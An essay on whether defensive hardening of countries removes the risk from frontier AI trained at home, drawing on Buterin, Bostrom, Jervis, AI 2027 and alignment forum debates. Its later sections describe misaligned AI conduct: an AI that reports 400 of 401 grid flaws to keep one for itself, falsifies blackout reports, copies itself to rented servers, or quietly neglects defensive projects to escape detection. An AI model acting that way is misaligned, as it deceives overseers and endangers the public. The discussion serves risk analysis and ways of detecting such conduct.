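# Continued frontier AI development inside defended territories

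## Hardened territories and the hope for a stable balance

Frontier AI development is the training and improvement of AI systems at or beyond the current limit of capability. Governments that worry about it can limit what developers build and who gets access. They can also strengthen everything around the systems, so that a dangerous AI, or a person using one, can do less damage. Some writers hope that if every country or bloc made itself hard enough to attack, the world might live through the arrival of very powerful AI without any one government, company or machine taking charge. But a country with strong defenses could still train whatever AI it liked at home. How much that matters depends on what the defenses do and what their advocates expect of them.

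### Hardening

Hardening means making targets such as software, people's health, infrastructure and institutions harder to harm, whoever the attacker is. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, sorts defensive technology into four areas.

In software, a web browser runs each application in a sandbox, which keeps it from opening arbitrary files on the computer, so a malicious program can steal less. In biology, air filters and lamps that emit far-UVC (a band of ultraviolet light that disables airborne germs) slow the spread of disease through a building, whether the virus is natural or made in a laboratory. In physical security, Buterin considers resilient infrastructure more neglected than missile shields. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, and Starlink's satellite internet did much to keep Ukraine connected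 during the Russian invasion. In information, Community Notes, the correction system on X (formerly Twitter), favors notes that users across the political spectrum approve, so the votes of one camp are not enough.

Reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is more easily in software than in the last area. A hacker who empties a stranger's digital wallet is clearly a thief, but a misleading post often has no obvious culprit, and defending against it takes some collective judgment about what is true.

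Call a country or bloc a defended territory once it has hardened itself well enough that outside attacks on it usually fail.

### What the balance measures

The offense-defense balance is the amount an attacker must spend to succeed divided by the amount the defender must spend to prevent it. A ratio above one favors the defender. Defense dominance is a stronger condition, in which defending is so much cheaper than attacking that attacks are rarely worthwhile. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, credits the political scientist Robert Jervis with starting offense-defense theory in 1978 as a way of judging how likely war is.

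The Course Correct, an essay series on misconceptions about the balance, uses an invented case to show that the balance depends on the attacker, the defender and the objective. Countryland, a nation of plains, wants half the territory of mountainous Nationplace. The mountains make attacking three times as expensive as defending, so the balance is 3:1. If Countryland wants all of Nationplace, whose population is too small to cover the whole country, the balance might drop to 1:1. If Countryland instead attacks Stateground, which has long and exposed coasts, the balance might be 1:2.

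The ratio alone does not determine whether an attack is worthwhile. Suppose an attempt costs the attacker c, succeeds with probability p, brings a gain G if it succeeds, and draws retaliation with an expected loss of R to the attacker. The attacker comes out ahead only if pG is larger than c + R. People who praise strong defenses may mean that fewer attacks succeed, which lowers p. They may mean that attacks do less damage, which helps the victim but need not lower G, since a thief's gain can differ greatly from the victim's loss. Or they may mean that nobody gains by attacking, because c + R exceeds pG for every possible attacker.

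*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes similar distinctions, using the example of a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to an arms manufacturer's staff. The company can keep staff contact details off the internet, and the state can threaten punishment, so that the criminal never starts. Training and warning tools make the emails fail. If the criminal gets in anyway, false documents planted on the company's servers reduce what a foreign buyer learns from the stolen files.

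One of these results can occur without the other. A filter that stops 99.99 percent of a million fraudulent emails lets a hundred through, and if sending the million costs almost nothing, the sender will keep trying. One of the propositions about cyber conflict that Lohn reviews is that defensive success does not discourage attackers. By contrast, by the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces, notably missile submarines, that could survive a first strike and retaliate. Neither side stood to gain by attacking, even though cities were no harder to destroy. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this a general objection, arguing that security has usually come from the threat of retaliation and seldom from defense being cheaper than attack. A stable balance between armed powers requires that nobody stand to gain by attacking, and hardening contributes to it only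 as far as it makes attacks expensive or hopeless.

### Defensive acceleration

Buterin calls his program d/acc. The name plays on e/acc, or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to speed up technological progress in general. The d stands for defensive, and also for decentralized, democratic and differential. "Differential" refers to his view that society should speed up some technologies ahead of others.

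The political argument is that defensive technology might protect everyone the way mountains protected Switzerland. Switzerland leaves large powers to its cantons and decides major questions by referendum, and Buterin attributes the survival of such a decentralized state partly to mountains that made it hard to invade. The open Eurasian steppe offered no such protection and produced no comparable state.

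Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, an essay from January of that year, gives the core idea as building technologies that shift the balance toward defense without handing more power to central authorities. The two halves support each other. Where defense is hard, Buterin expects a period of general war and then rule by the strongest. He also works out what happens to anyone who drops part of the program:

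- Spreading technology widely without favoring defense leaves a standing risk of catastrophe, or of a self-appointed protector who settles permanently at the top.
- Favoring defense under central control fails when the center is itself the source of the danger. One of his examples is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne.
- Decentralized defense combined with a general slowdown gives up large benefits, and whoever cheats on the slowdown gets ahead.

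To give reluctant owners a reason to pay for hardening, the same essay suggests making operators legally liable for damages if an AI hijacks their equipment while causing a catastrophe. Buterin concedes there that accelerating good technology may not be enough if superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, is only a few years off, and he adds a proposal for pausing much of the world's computing power.

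Buterin (2025) states this hope in its strongest form in *My response to AI 2027*. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its two endings, a single AI system kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the leading AI in the story gains enormous powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they were. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with filters and sensors. The defenders also do not have to win outright, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has much to lose, and a high chance that its attack would even partly fail could deter it.

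A stable balance among hardened territories requires three conditions. Local authorities that the leading AI does not control must run physical security. The leading AI must be unable to hack everyone's defenses at once. It must also not control public information so completely that nobody bothers to prepare. If these conditions hold, many actors keep comparable AI, each uses it for its own protection, and no power has to police the world.

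### Sheep, wolves and black balls

Buterin wants more defenses that "armor the sheep" and fewer that "hunt down all the wolves". Hunting wolves means finding each dangerous actor and stopping it in time, which requires surveillance and, for worldwide threats, someone with worldwide reach. Armor protects people without anyone having to identify the attacker. A more secure internet reduces the need to pursue individual hackers across borders, and faster vaccines reduce the need to coerce people who spread disease. Buterin gives two reasons not to rely on hunting. It is unworkable in a world without a dominant power, because when one state tries to police the others, they think it is preparing to attack. A powerful AI could also take over a central system of control and turn it on the people it was meant to protect.

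The case for hunting down dangerous actors comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody knows how to uninvent a technology. As an example, he imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Banning research would only delay the spread of the secret, and the materials are easy to get. If one person in a million would use such a device whatever the punishment, there would be eight thousand such people in a world of eight billion.

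The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people and states act on a wide range of motives, including a few apocalyptic ones. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

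Terrorists with homemade bombs are only one way this could happen. Bostrom also describes weapons that reward whichever state strikes first, and lists AI among the technologies that might create that incentive. Policing citizens wouldn't stop a government from striking, so his general remedy combines near-perfect preventive policing within states with global governance strong enough to bind them. He sketches a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones while software watches for suspicious acts. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. He compares a state that refused to guard against a sufficiently deadly technology, even out of respect for its citizens' freedom, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

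Bostrom and Buterin both want protective technologies to arrive before destructive ones, which Bostrom calls differential technological development. Bostrom doubts that this is enough where protection stays much harder to build than the weapon, or where destruction keeps the advantage even once technology has matured. Buterin's 2023 essay grants that defensive solutions do not work in every domain. They differ on whether some future technology will lack an adequate defense and, if one does, whether that is a worse danger than a world government in the wrong hands. Bostrom treats the truth of his vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also admits that a bad world government might never allow a better alternative, and he does not weigh the two dangers against each other. His argument shows that hardening is not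 guaranteed to work in general, but it gives no probability that hardening will fail for any particular technology, including AI.

### Defensive technology in an undefended system

Another objection does not depend on a black ball. Two rivals have two offense-defense balances between them, one for each direction of attack, and a world of many states has many more. This is a problem for what The Course Correct calls "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that safety is mainly a matter of speeding up defensive inventions until defense dominates.

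In the example of Countryland and Nationplace, Countryland attacks at 3:1, meaning it must spend three times as much as Nationplace to attack. If Nationplace has built its forces for offense and can attack at 1:6, Countryland must spend six times as much as Nationplace to defend itself. Multiplying the two ratios gives a compound balance of 1:2, which favors offense overall. Both options are bad for Countryland, but attacking is cheaper than defending, so it has a reason to strike first. If Countryland builds fortifications that bring Nationplace's attack ratio to 1:1, the compound balance becomes 3:1 and both sides prefer not to attack.

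But Stateground has secretly stockpiled a contagious biological weapon, which it has not used until now for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. Countryland's sealed frontier removes that fear. If the balance between the two falls to 1:50, the geometric mean of 3 and 1/50 is about 1/4, and the system as a whole favors offense, even though Countryland built only defenses.

This is a thought experiment with chosen numbers, and the essay leaves open whether averaging is the right way to combine balances. But the mechanism also applies to real hardening, since a bloc that filters its own air and vaccinates its own people has less to fear from a pathogen it releases on others. Buterin's preference for open, widely shared defenses addresses part of the problem, because filters in every country protect the likely victims too. The problem remains while some territories are well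 ahead of others. The essay concludes that careful steering toward defense should be one of several measures, alongside alliances and institutions that can find and neutralize threats.

AI complicates the balance because the same program may serve both attack and defense. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, point out that an AI able to discover software flaws quickly helps attackers exploit them and defenders patch them first. Broad restrictions on such tools can therefore slow down defenders. Defenders also need more from the tools they adopt. A hospital or power company needs assurance that an AI security tool is reliable, and no standard method for providing it exists, whereas a criminal can use whatever works some of the time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues leave open which side AI will favor and say this depends partly on choices about access to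 models, research funding and deployment standards. Lohn reviews nine arguments for an attacker's advantage in cyberspace and nine for a defender's, and also finds no single answer to which side AI will help.

### The assumption of comparable AI

Hardening can therefore protect many targets from many attackers, and under favorable conditions it might give rival powers little reason to strike. Those conditions include which AI capabilities exist and how widely they have spread. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation to AI as reducing harm while holding both of these fixed, but in practice developers change them. Buterin accepts that defense becomes unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else even somewhat keeps up.

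Buterin had raised the worry himself in 2023, when he called a world of many balanced AIs "an inherently unstable equilibrium". He drew partly on his own experience with Ethereum, where one program, Prysm, once ran more than 70 percent of the network. Its share fell below 45 percent only because people worked deliberately to reduce it. With AI, the drift toward a single leader could be much faster. If two rivals' systems both double in capability every year, a leader who is twice as capable stays twice as capable. But if better AI also speeds up AI research, the leader might double every six months while the rival still takes a year. The leader would then be four times as capable after one year and eight times after two. Buterin saw no force that could restore the balance once AIs had become more powerful than people.

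Meanwhile, each defended territory would continue to train new systems. It is unclear what would keep those systems comparable with everyone else's and under the control of the people who built them.

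## Why strong defenses leave domestic AI development untouched

Domestic development is frontier AI development that an actor carries out inside territory it controls. The argument that hardening does not remove the danger from it has four premises:

1. Hardening acts on attempts to harm a protected target.
2. Training an AI system at home is not such an attempt, and it needs no outsider's consent.
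3. An actor that is safe from attack still has reasons to continue training.
4. Continued training may produce a system far stronger than anyone designed the defenses to withstand. It may also produce a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.

Hardening alone therefore does not remove the risk from domestic AI development, because countries would not stop building dangerous systems just because they had become hard to attack. Hardening may still do a great deal of good once such a system exists, and this argument does not establish how probable a disaster is.

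### Armor and the training run

Good defenses work regardless of who the attacker is. A patched hospital server resists an intruding program even if the hospital's own government wrote it, so a country that hardens itself is also better protected against its own AI accidents. The argument that strong defenses leave domestic AI development untouched therefore cannot assume that those defenses only stop foreign threats.

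Defenses block or reduce harm at the point of impact, but training an AI model normally has no impact outside the data center. Chips adjust billions of numbers until the model performs better. Filters and patches can only help once someone uses the system or the system acts by itself. That can happen soon after training. In 2026, AI systems under test broke into the computers of outside companies. Better security at those companies might have stopped the break-ins, but the systems would still have existed.

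Defenders can also improve their protection as they learn. Buterin imagines an automatic pipeline that goes from discovering a new pathogen to producing instructions for tuning people's immune systems against it. Such a pipeline would help against unforeseen threats, as long as the defenders could still respond after the first encounter.

The claim that training needs no outsider's consent is not absolute, because a country that buys its chips abroad can lose its supply. This gives the sellers some influence over what it trains. But that influence comes from controlling something training requires, and a neighbor does not gain it by filtering its air or patching its software.

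States have also demanded a say in each other's internal affairs when they felt vulnerable to the consequences. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, recalls the doctrine of Metternich, the Austrian statesman who supervised the politics of the Italian states after the Napoleonic Wars. Metternich held that every state is sovereign at home, but that its mistakes there may disturb its neighbors, so the great powers have a duty to watch over the small ones. Britain rejected the doctrine, and Jervis attributes the difference to vulnerability. Austria had strong neighbors on every side, and foreign revolutions encouraged unrest within its borders. Britain was an island with stable politics, and could still stop an aggressor after waiting for his intentions to become clear. Advocates of hardening hope to put every country in Britain's position, which would require that other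 countries could still stop a dangerous AI system after it had shown what it could do.

### Security as a reason to stop

Jervis's theory is also the best reason to doubt that a secure country would keep racing. He describes a security dilemma in which many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Between the world wars, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy also threatened other countries because it could raid their coasts or cut off their trade. The dilemma eases when defense has the advantage over offense, and eases further when other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

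When defense has the advantage, an arms race tends to slow and stop. If one dollar of defense cancels two dollars of offense and a country buys $100 million of weapons, its neighbor can restore its safety with $50 million. The first country then responds with $25 million, and the sums shrink until both stop. Jervis adds that if defense is cheap enough, each side can ignore much of what the other builds. A country whose power grid, hospitals and armed forces could survive anything a rival's next model might attempt would have no military reason to match that model.

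The calculation depends on each response being smaller than the move that provoked it. If better AI speeds up AI research, the leader pulls further ahead while the follower prepares an answer, and the responses may have to grow. A country might also feel safe against every existing weapon and still fear the next one. Jervis cites the American debate over a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. Strong defenses settle such a dispute only if people believe those defenses would hold against an unseen breakthrough.

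Jervis mainly asks why states arm even when they would be content to keep what they have. Companies and governments also want better AI for income, medicine and prestige, which are no less attractive when the country is secure. Some advocates of hardening also recommend continued competition. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an outline of a 2026 report by IFP, an American policy institute, calls for technologies that help society withstand and recover from AI-driven disruption. It also calls for extending the American lead over China to buy time for managing risks and to gain leverage in negotiations.

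### Telling a training run apart

Jervis gives even more weight to whether outsiders can tell defense from offense than to which has the advantage. He argues that an advantage for defense only softens the security dilemma, while a clear difference between protective and threatening forces nearly abolishes it. States that want peace can then recognize each other, get a warning when a neighbor begins to buy offensive weapons, and agree to ban those weapons. His clearest examples of defensive arms are forts, fixed guns, and land mines that close an invasion route, none of which can move. Weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive.

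A trained model, unlike a fort, is a file that its owner can copy to any data center in the world and use for attack or defense. Someone who watches only the training run learns even less about the model's purpose, because the owner can choose the use later. Purpose was hard to judge even with ordinary weapons. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Jervis replies that many cases are clear, and that negotiators did agree that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially valuable to an attacker. There is no obvious equivalent among training runs for general-purpose models.

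Outsiders have a better chance of detecting a large training run. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that, even under pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances. Existing hardware would be enough to verify some agreements, while others would require major investment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a limit on the computation used in a training run. Inspectors would check compliance by tracking AI chips and how their owners use them.

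Separating training from running finished models is harder, particularly at short notice. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* discusses unplugging the cables between racks of chips, which would slow the constant data exchange that training requires, and recomputing a sample of a data center's outputs to confirm that they came from a finished model. According to the post, it is still unclear whether anyone could put such checks in place quickly.

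None of these methods would reveal whether a training run is meant for defense. An agreement that caps every run avoids this problem because inspectors need to know only each run's size. Without such an agreement, well-defended countries that train AI at home would meet Jervis's condition that defense has the advantage, but not his condition that defensive preparations can be distinguished from offensive ones, so a milder form of the security dilemma would persist.

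### Racing and restraint

Jervis uses two games to describe the choice between cooperating and arming. In the Stag Hunt, which he takes from Rousseau, every hunter would most like to catch the stag together, but each will chase a rabbit if he expects the others to do so. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither defected. Jervis argues that a state with strong defenses loses less if it is exploited, so it can wait and see what the other does.

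In a simple model of the game between two defended territories, A and B, each either restrains its AI development or races. If both restrain it, each gets a payoff of zero. A territory that races gains b in profit, prestige and useful inventions, but has an expected loss of d from accidents with its own systems. Its racing also causes the other territory an expected loss of s from harm that crosses the border. A territory that holds back while the other races loses a further f by falling behind. The table uses invented values of 3 for b, 2 for d and 4 for s. The value of f is 5 when weak defenses make falling behind dangerous, and 0 when defenses are strong.

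| A's choice | B's choice | A's payoff | Weak defenses (f = 5) | Strong defenses (f = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | Restrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Restrain | b − d | 1 | 1 |
| Restrain | Race | −s − f | −9 | −4 |
| Race | Race | b − d − s | −3 | −3 |

If B restrains, A gains by racing whenever b is larger than d. If B races, A gains by racing whenever b + f is larger than d. With these numbers, each country races whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint (0 each) to mutual racing (−3 each). The two countries are still in a Prisoner's Dilemma even though strong defenses have removed all the harm of falling behind.

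If b is lowered to 1, the benefit of racing no longer outweighs the harm from the accidents it causes. With weak defenses, the result is a Stag Hunt. A gets −1 if it races alone, so it holds back if B does. If B races, A gets −5 by racing and −9 by holding back, so it races too. Strong defenses raise the −9 to −4, which makes restraint A's better choice whatever B does. In this case Jervis's theory holds, and the premise that a safe country continues to race is false.

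Hardening may also reduce d, because it protects a country from its own accidents. If d falls from 2 to 0.5 while b stays at 1, racing becomes worthwhile again. The same filters and patches that make it safer to hold back also make it less dangerous to be reckless. A secure country's choice therefore depends heavily on how its leaders weigh the gains from AI against the danger at home, and hardening can tip that judgment toward racing.

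In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, Holden Karnofsky argues that the AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma because too many of the players do not want to slow down, even together. Some do not believe in the risks and others may accept them. He expects that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries left the industry. In the model, such players think b is larger than d + s, so they prefer that both sides race. Karnofsky works at the AI company Anthropic, which his wife co-founded, so he has a stake in the conclusion that staying in the race is defensible, though this does not affect whether his argument is sound.

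Some later evidence points the other way. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) reports that over a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. An endorsement commits a company to little, but this one at least suggests that some leading developers would rather slow down together than race. According to the article, advanced AI will destabilize society whether a country develops it at home or a rival does so abroad. The article also argues that China would have strong incentives to agree to a slowdown if the United States slowed down first and offered mutual audits. Those incentives come from a shared fear of the technology, which security against foreign attack does not create.

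### If progress slows

The last premise requires that continued training might outgrow the defenses or produce a misaligned system. AI progress could instead slow or meet bottlenecks. Suppose AI can speed up a fraction p of the work of AI research without limit, while the rest takes as long as before. Research overall then becomes at most 1/(1 − p) times as fast. If half the time goes to waiting for chips, electricity or experimental results, unlimited AI labor only doubles the pace. If waiting takes up a tenth of the time, the pace can increase at most tenfold.

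A slowdown in AI progress would give defenders time, and might let the second-best developer catch up with the best. But it would have to come before AI became strong enough to beat the defenses, and nobody has shown that AI has a natural limit below that level. Bottlenecks also slow the defenders. Fitting air filters to every school takes factories and workers, while a model that is better at finding software flaws can help an attacker as soon as its training ends. A plateau would not remove the danger of misalignment either, since a system can pursue the wrong aims without being far ahead of its rivals.

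Some defenses may also hold against much more capable attackers. A comment on *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* gives the example of public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secrets over an open network. Experts widely assumed it was impossible until it was invented in the 1970s. It gave defenders an enormous advantage, which lasts as long as the mathematics behind the encryption stays hard to break.

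Opponents of this hope point out that the defenses must hold everywhere at once. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* recommends several overlapping layers of defense, so that one layer covers the holes in another. It warns that an AI could undo the other defenses by winning in any single domain sufficient for a takeover, and concludes that the overall balance is uncertain. In a comment under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, questions whether gradual progress would always keep defensive AI ahead. The premise is only that continued training may produce a system the defenses cannot handle, and a slowdown makes that less likely but does not rule it out.

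### Four possible outcomes

How much hardening helps depends on what happens after the training. Suppose first that a government has an obedient system and uses it abroad. Before making a territorial demand, it orders the system to find flaws in a neighbor's power grid and water pumps. The neighbor's hardening is a direct defense against this attack, but the result depends on how far the system exceeds what the neighbor prepared for. The attacker's own hardening makes the attack more tempting, because retaliation would hurt less. Jervis warns that when a state is invulnerable because it is stronger than most others, it can exploit them from a secure base. He cites a remark that Churchill attributed to the German foreign minister in 1936, that once Germany had fortified its western border and the countries of Central Europe saw that France could not enter German territory, they would begin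 to feel very differently about their foreign policies.

An obedient system is dangerous in this way even though it has no fault its developers could have corrected. *ASI existential risk*, an essay on artificial superintelligence, argues that the fundamental danger is the power such systems would confer and the easier access they would give to dangerous technologies. It considers loss of control secondary, and adds that people who find a rogue AI implausible often mistakenly dismiss the whole danger.

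A misaligned system might harm only its host country. Suppose a country gives control of its electricity supply to an AI system trained to keep costs down. The system finds that long blackouts in poor districts save money, and it falsifies the reports that would reveal them. Neighboring countries run separate grids with separate software, so the harm doesn't cross the border. Their defenses work as intended, but the host's own population still suffers. Outsiders may object on moral grounds, but they have a weaker claim to interfere than they would if the harm reached them. In the model above, s is zero, and the host bears all the harm from the risk it took.

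A misaligned system could also cross borders. It might copy itself to rented servers in several countries, earn money under false names, and attack once it had enough copies running. Armor's ability to work against any attacker matters most here, since every well-secured server is one less place to hide. Deterrence is less useful, because the system has no cities or population to threaten. Karnofsky is moderately hopeful about such a contest, arguing in the interview that the side with 90 percent of the resources has usually won, and that the AIs of several responsible companies could detect and counter rogue ones. He also says that humanity would be in deep trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons. If every defended territory trained its systems by similar methods with similar flaws, having many territories would offer less protection than one might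 expect from their number.

Finally, a country might outgrow the others without attacking anyone. Suppose a country with 10 percent of world output uses AI to double its economy every year, while everyone else grows by 3 percent. After five years it would produce about 75 percent of world output without having done anything a filter or firewall could stop. Jervis thought that nonmilitary instruments are rarely powerful enough to threaten a major state's vital interests, but he made that judgment in a world where no economy grew nearly this fast. A country with three-quarters of world output could build more factories than all its rivals combined, and more weapons if it chose. At some size, its lead would become a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could overpower everyone else. If the other countries hardened their defenses, it would need more power to do so, but its growth would not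 slow.

### Earlier statements of the worry

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes was mainly concerned with misaligned systems that escape. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with abilities about as broad as a human's. Byrnes concluded that powerful and well-behaved AGIs would in many scenarios fail to protect the world from out-of-control ones. Attacking may be easier than defending, people may not trust a good AGI enough to let it act, and the defenders may lack resources. He doubted that better cybersecurity, resilience or global coordination would solve these problems.

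The remaining options were extreme. Someone could forcibly prevent the creation of any AGI, hand the defense to a friendly AGI that no longer accepted human correction, or build a vast defensive system after a first catastrophe. Byrnes thought it unlikely that anyone would do these things. Seth Herd, another writer on AI alignment, notes that Byrnes focuses on attacks that come before society has fully hardened its defenses, especially on an AI that starts a nuclear war. Herd considers this less likely because he expects developers to mostly succeed in making AI follow instructions. Because the attacks come early, the scenario is also weaker evidence about territories whose defenses are already complete.

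Karnofsky (2022) argues in *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* that even AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated against humanity. One critic answered that this scenario, in which hundreds of millions of AIs do scientific research and then turn on their employers, leaves out geopolitics. Rival states would be watching each other's projects from the start.

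Karnofsky addressed part of that problem the same year. He compared AI developers to racers crossing a minefield where a single mine could endanger everyone, so a careful racer gains little if a careless one is running alongside. One of his remedies was hardening, in which a cautious developer could use its AI to find and patch security holes around the world before less cautious developers caught up. But he acknowledged that dangerous systems might do catastrophic damage even against safe systems with several times the resources. In that case, he wrote, governments might have to suppress dangerous AI projects everywhere, if necessary by cyberattack or the threat of military force. So for Karnofsky, whether hardening is enough depends on the offense-defense balance, while Byrnes expected it to fail.

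Herd's own argument, from 2024, assumes that developers solve the technical problem of making AI do what its owners tell it. He expects the first owners of AGI to lack either the means or the nerve to stop others from building their own. AGIs that can improve themselves would then spread until somebody ordered one to hide, grow stronger and take over. Better network security would not be enough, in his view, because the AGI could build factories out of sight, underground or eventually in space, and keep inventing weapons until one worked. Herd concludes that the world might survive a handful of superintelligent systems under a few governments, though not indefinitely. He hopes leaders will see the danger and declare a worldwide moratorium on further development.

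Critics objected that if the first to attack wins, the first owner of AGI could stop everyone else, and the spread that Herd fears need not happen. Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be very hard to carry out, or so bloody that people put it off. Others doubted that attackers have such an advantage outside biology. One pointed to nuclear deterrence, where each additional armed state adds to the coalition an aggressor would face. Another observed that if AI lets resources grow exponentially, it does so for defenders too. Herd agreed, but expected the most ruthless owner to use that growth first, while decent governments hesitated to turn the Moon or much of the Earth over to military industry.

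A later essay argued for stability on the grounds that attackers also face a dilemma: they must stay hidden through every step, while defenders need to notice only one, and a larger attack is easier to notice. Herd answered that this assumes an attack the victims can survive, an attacker they can punish and a limited territory they can monitor, and that a superintelligence could get around all three. He thought this reasoning might apply while AI remained near the human level, and might continue to apply if everyone agreed not to build anything stronger.

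## A misaligned system that starts inside the defenses

An AI system trained by a domestic company starts out inside the country's defenses, while a foreign attacker has to get past them. The system has accounts on the company's network because it needs them for its work. It runs on the company's own chips, so it does not have to rent or steal computing power. Its developers expect it to be helpful and may assume an odd action is a mistake. If it is also the most capable system in the country, the government will want its help building the defenses.

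Suppose the operator of a power grid asks a misaligned AI system to search the control software for flaws. It finds 401 but reports only 400. Engineers fix those 400 and check the result with weaker tools, which miss the remaining flaw. The grid is now much harder for outsiders to break into, but the AI system can still use the unreported flaw to shut it down.

### The scenario in dispute

In the ending of *AI 2027* that Buterin criticizes, the AI that kills nearly everyone is an insider of this kind. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, races against a Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain wrongly believes it has solved misalignment, and the government trusts the result. By 2030 a single AI, Consensus-1, is covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and the remaining people are in its way. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them silently infect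 almost everyone, and then sets them off with a chemical spray. Drones kill the few survivors. In the other ending, the United States slows its AI program at a critical moment to make sure people can follow the leading system's reasoning.

Buterin estimates how well technologies already under development would work against such an attack. Cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, prompt warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and even a crude boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, so if the average patient would otherwise infect 15 others, they would infect fewer than one and the outbreak would die out. Sensors that detect unfamiliar viruses in the environment would also make it hard to infect the world unnoticed. Buterin grants that a full biological war against an AI would still be extremely dangerous, and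 that these measures do not protect against mosquito-sized killer drones.

### Who would run the defenses

Someone outside Consensus-1's control has to hold all of this equipment. That is why Buterin's three conditions for a stable balance cover physical security, hacking and public information.

Buterin thinks physical security could end up under local or centralized control. Some countries have centralized police forces and others have local ones, and powerful AI will force all of them to rebuild. A government could lazily give the whole job to one contractor, or it could combine locally developed tools with open-source ones.

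Buterin is more confident than most security experts that defenders could keep the leading AI from hacking all their systems at once. An attacker who alone has a superhuman bug finder will find many bugs, but once such tools are public, developers can use them to find and fix bugs before releasing a program. Buterin expects the remaining flaws to lie mostly in unimportant software, or in cases where people struggle to say what they want a program to do. Neither applies to keeping intruders from taking over a life-support system, because the software is important and the requirement is easy to state.

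To keep the leading AI from controlling public information, Buterin relies on an internet that is splitting into separate communities, and on AI programs that run on people's own devices and warn them of manipulation. A person facing a superhuman persuader would have a program nearly as capable as the persuader. Getting these programs to everyone in time would be difficult, so he would start with the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions.

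Each of these arguments depends on a second AI that is strong and does not serve the first. A city police force that runs on copies of Consensus-1 is not truly independent. Kokotajlo addressed this point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, his annotated repost of Buterin's essay. He accepted that a rival with a well-behaved superintelligence could foil any particular attack by careful preparation, that real events would probably be messier than his scenario, and that slower AI progress would leave more room for defense. But he did not expect such a rival to exist. In his scenario for 2028, the leading companies buy, join or crush their competitors, so nearly all the new medicines and machines come from the AIs of OpenBrain and DeepCent. DeepCent could perhaps supply an analyzer strong enough to check OpenBrain's claims, but it raced just as hard and its AI is misaligned too. American leaders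 would not trust a Chinese analyzer anyway, and Kokotajlo thinks they would be right.

### Defenses that never get built

If everyone depends on the same few AIs for new technology, those AIs can take over without breaking through any defense. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, observed in the same discussion that if one defensive invention would prevent a takeover, the AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Another commenter imagined an AI that designs a virus and a filter that stops every other virus.

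Tom Davidson, who researches the effects of rapid AI progress, doubted that an AI could hold back in this way undetected. People might notice that it had missed an idea it should have had. They could then train it not to hold back, which might also remove the misalignment.

Kokotajlo thought the AI could easily avoid suspicion, because people would not agree on what it ought to be building. He compared it to OpenAI. If the company's leaders cared a great deal about preventing a concentration of power, he argued, they would be developing better ways to govern AI companies and lobbying to make them mandatory. They do little of this, but few people treat that as proof of bad intentions, because people don't agree that they obviously should be doing it. A misaligned AI could likewise run many impressive defensive projects and neglect only those that would stop it.

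Davidson proposed a test in which the company asks its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and human experts separately write their own list. If the experts have an excellent idea that the AI left out, that is some evidence of misalignment, and the company can train against it. Davidson hoped such training would carry over to other kinds of holding back. He admitted that OpenBrain was unlikely to make the effort and that it was unclear how much it would help.

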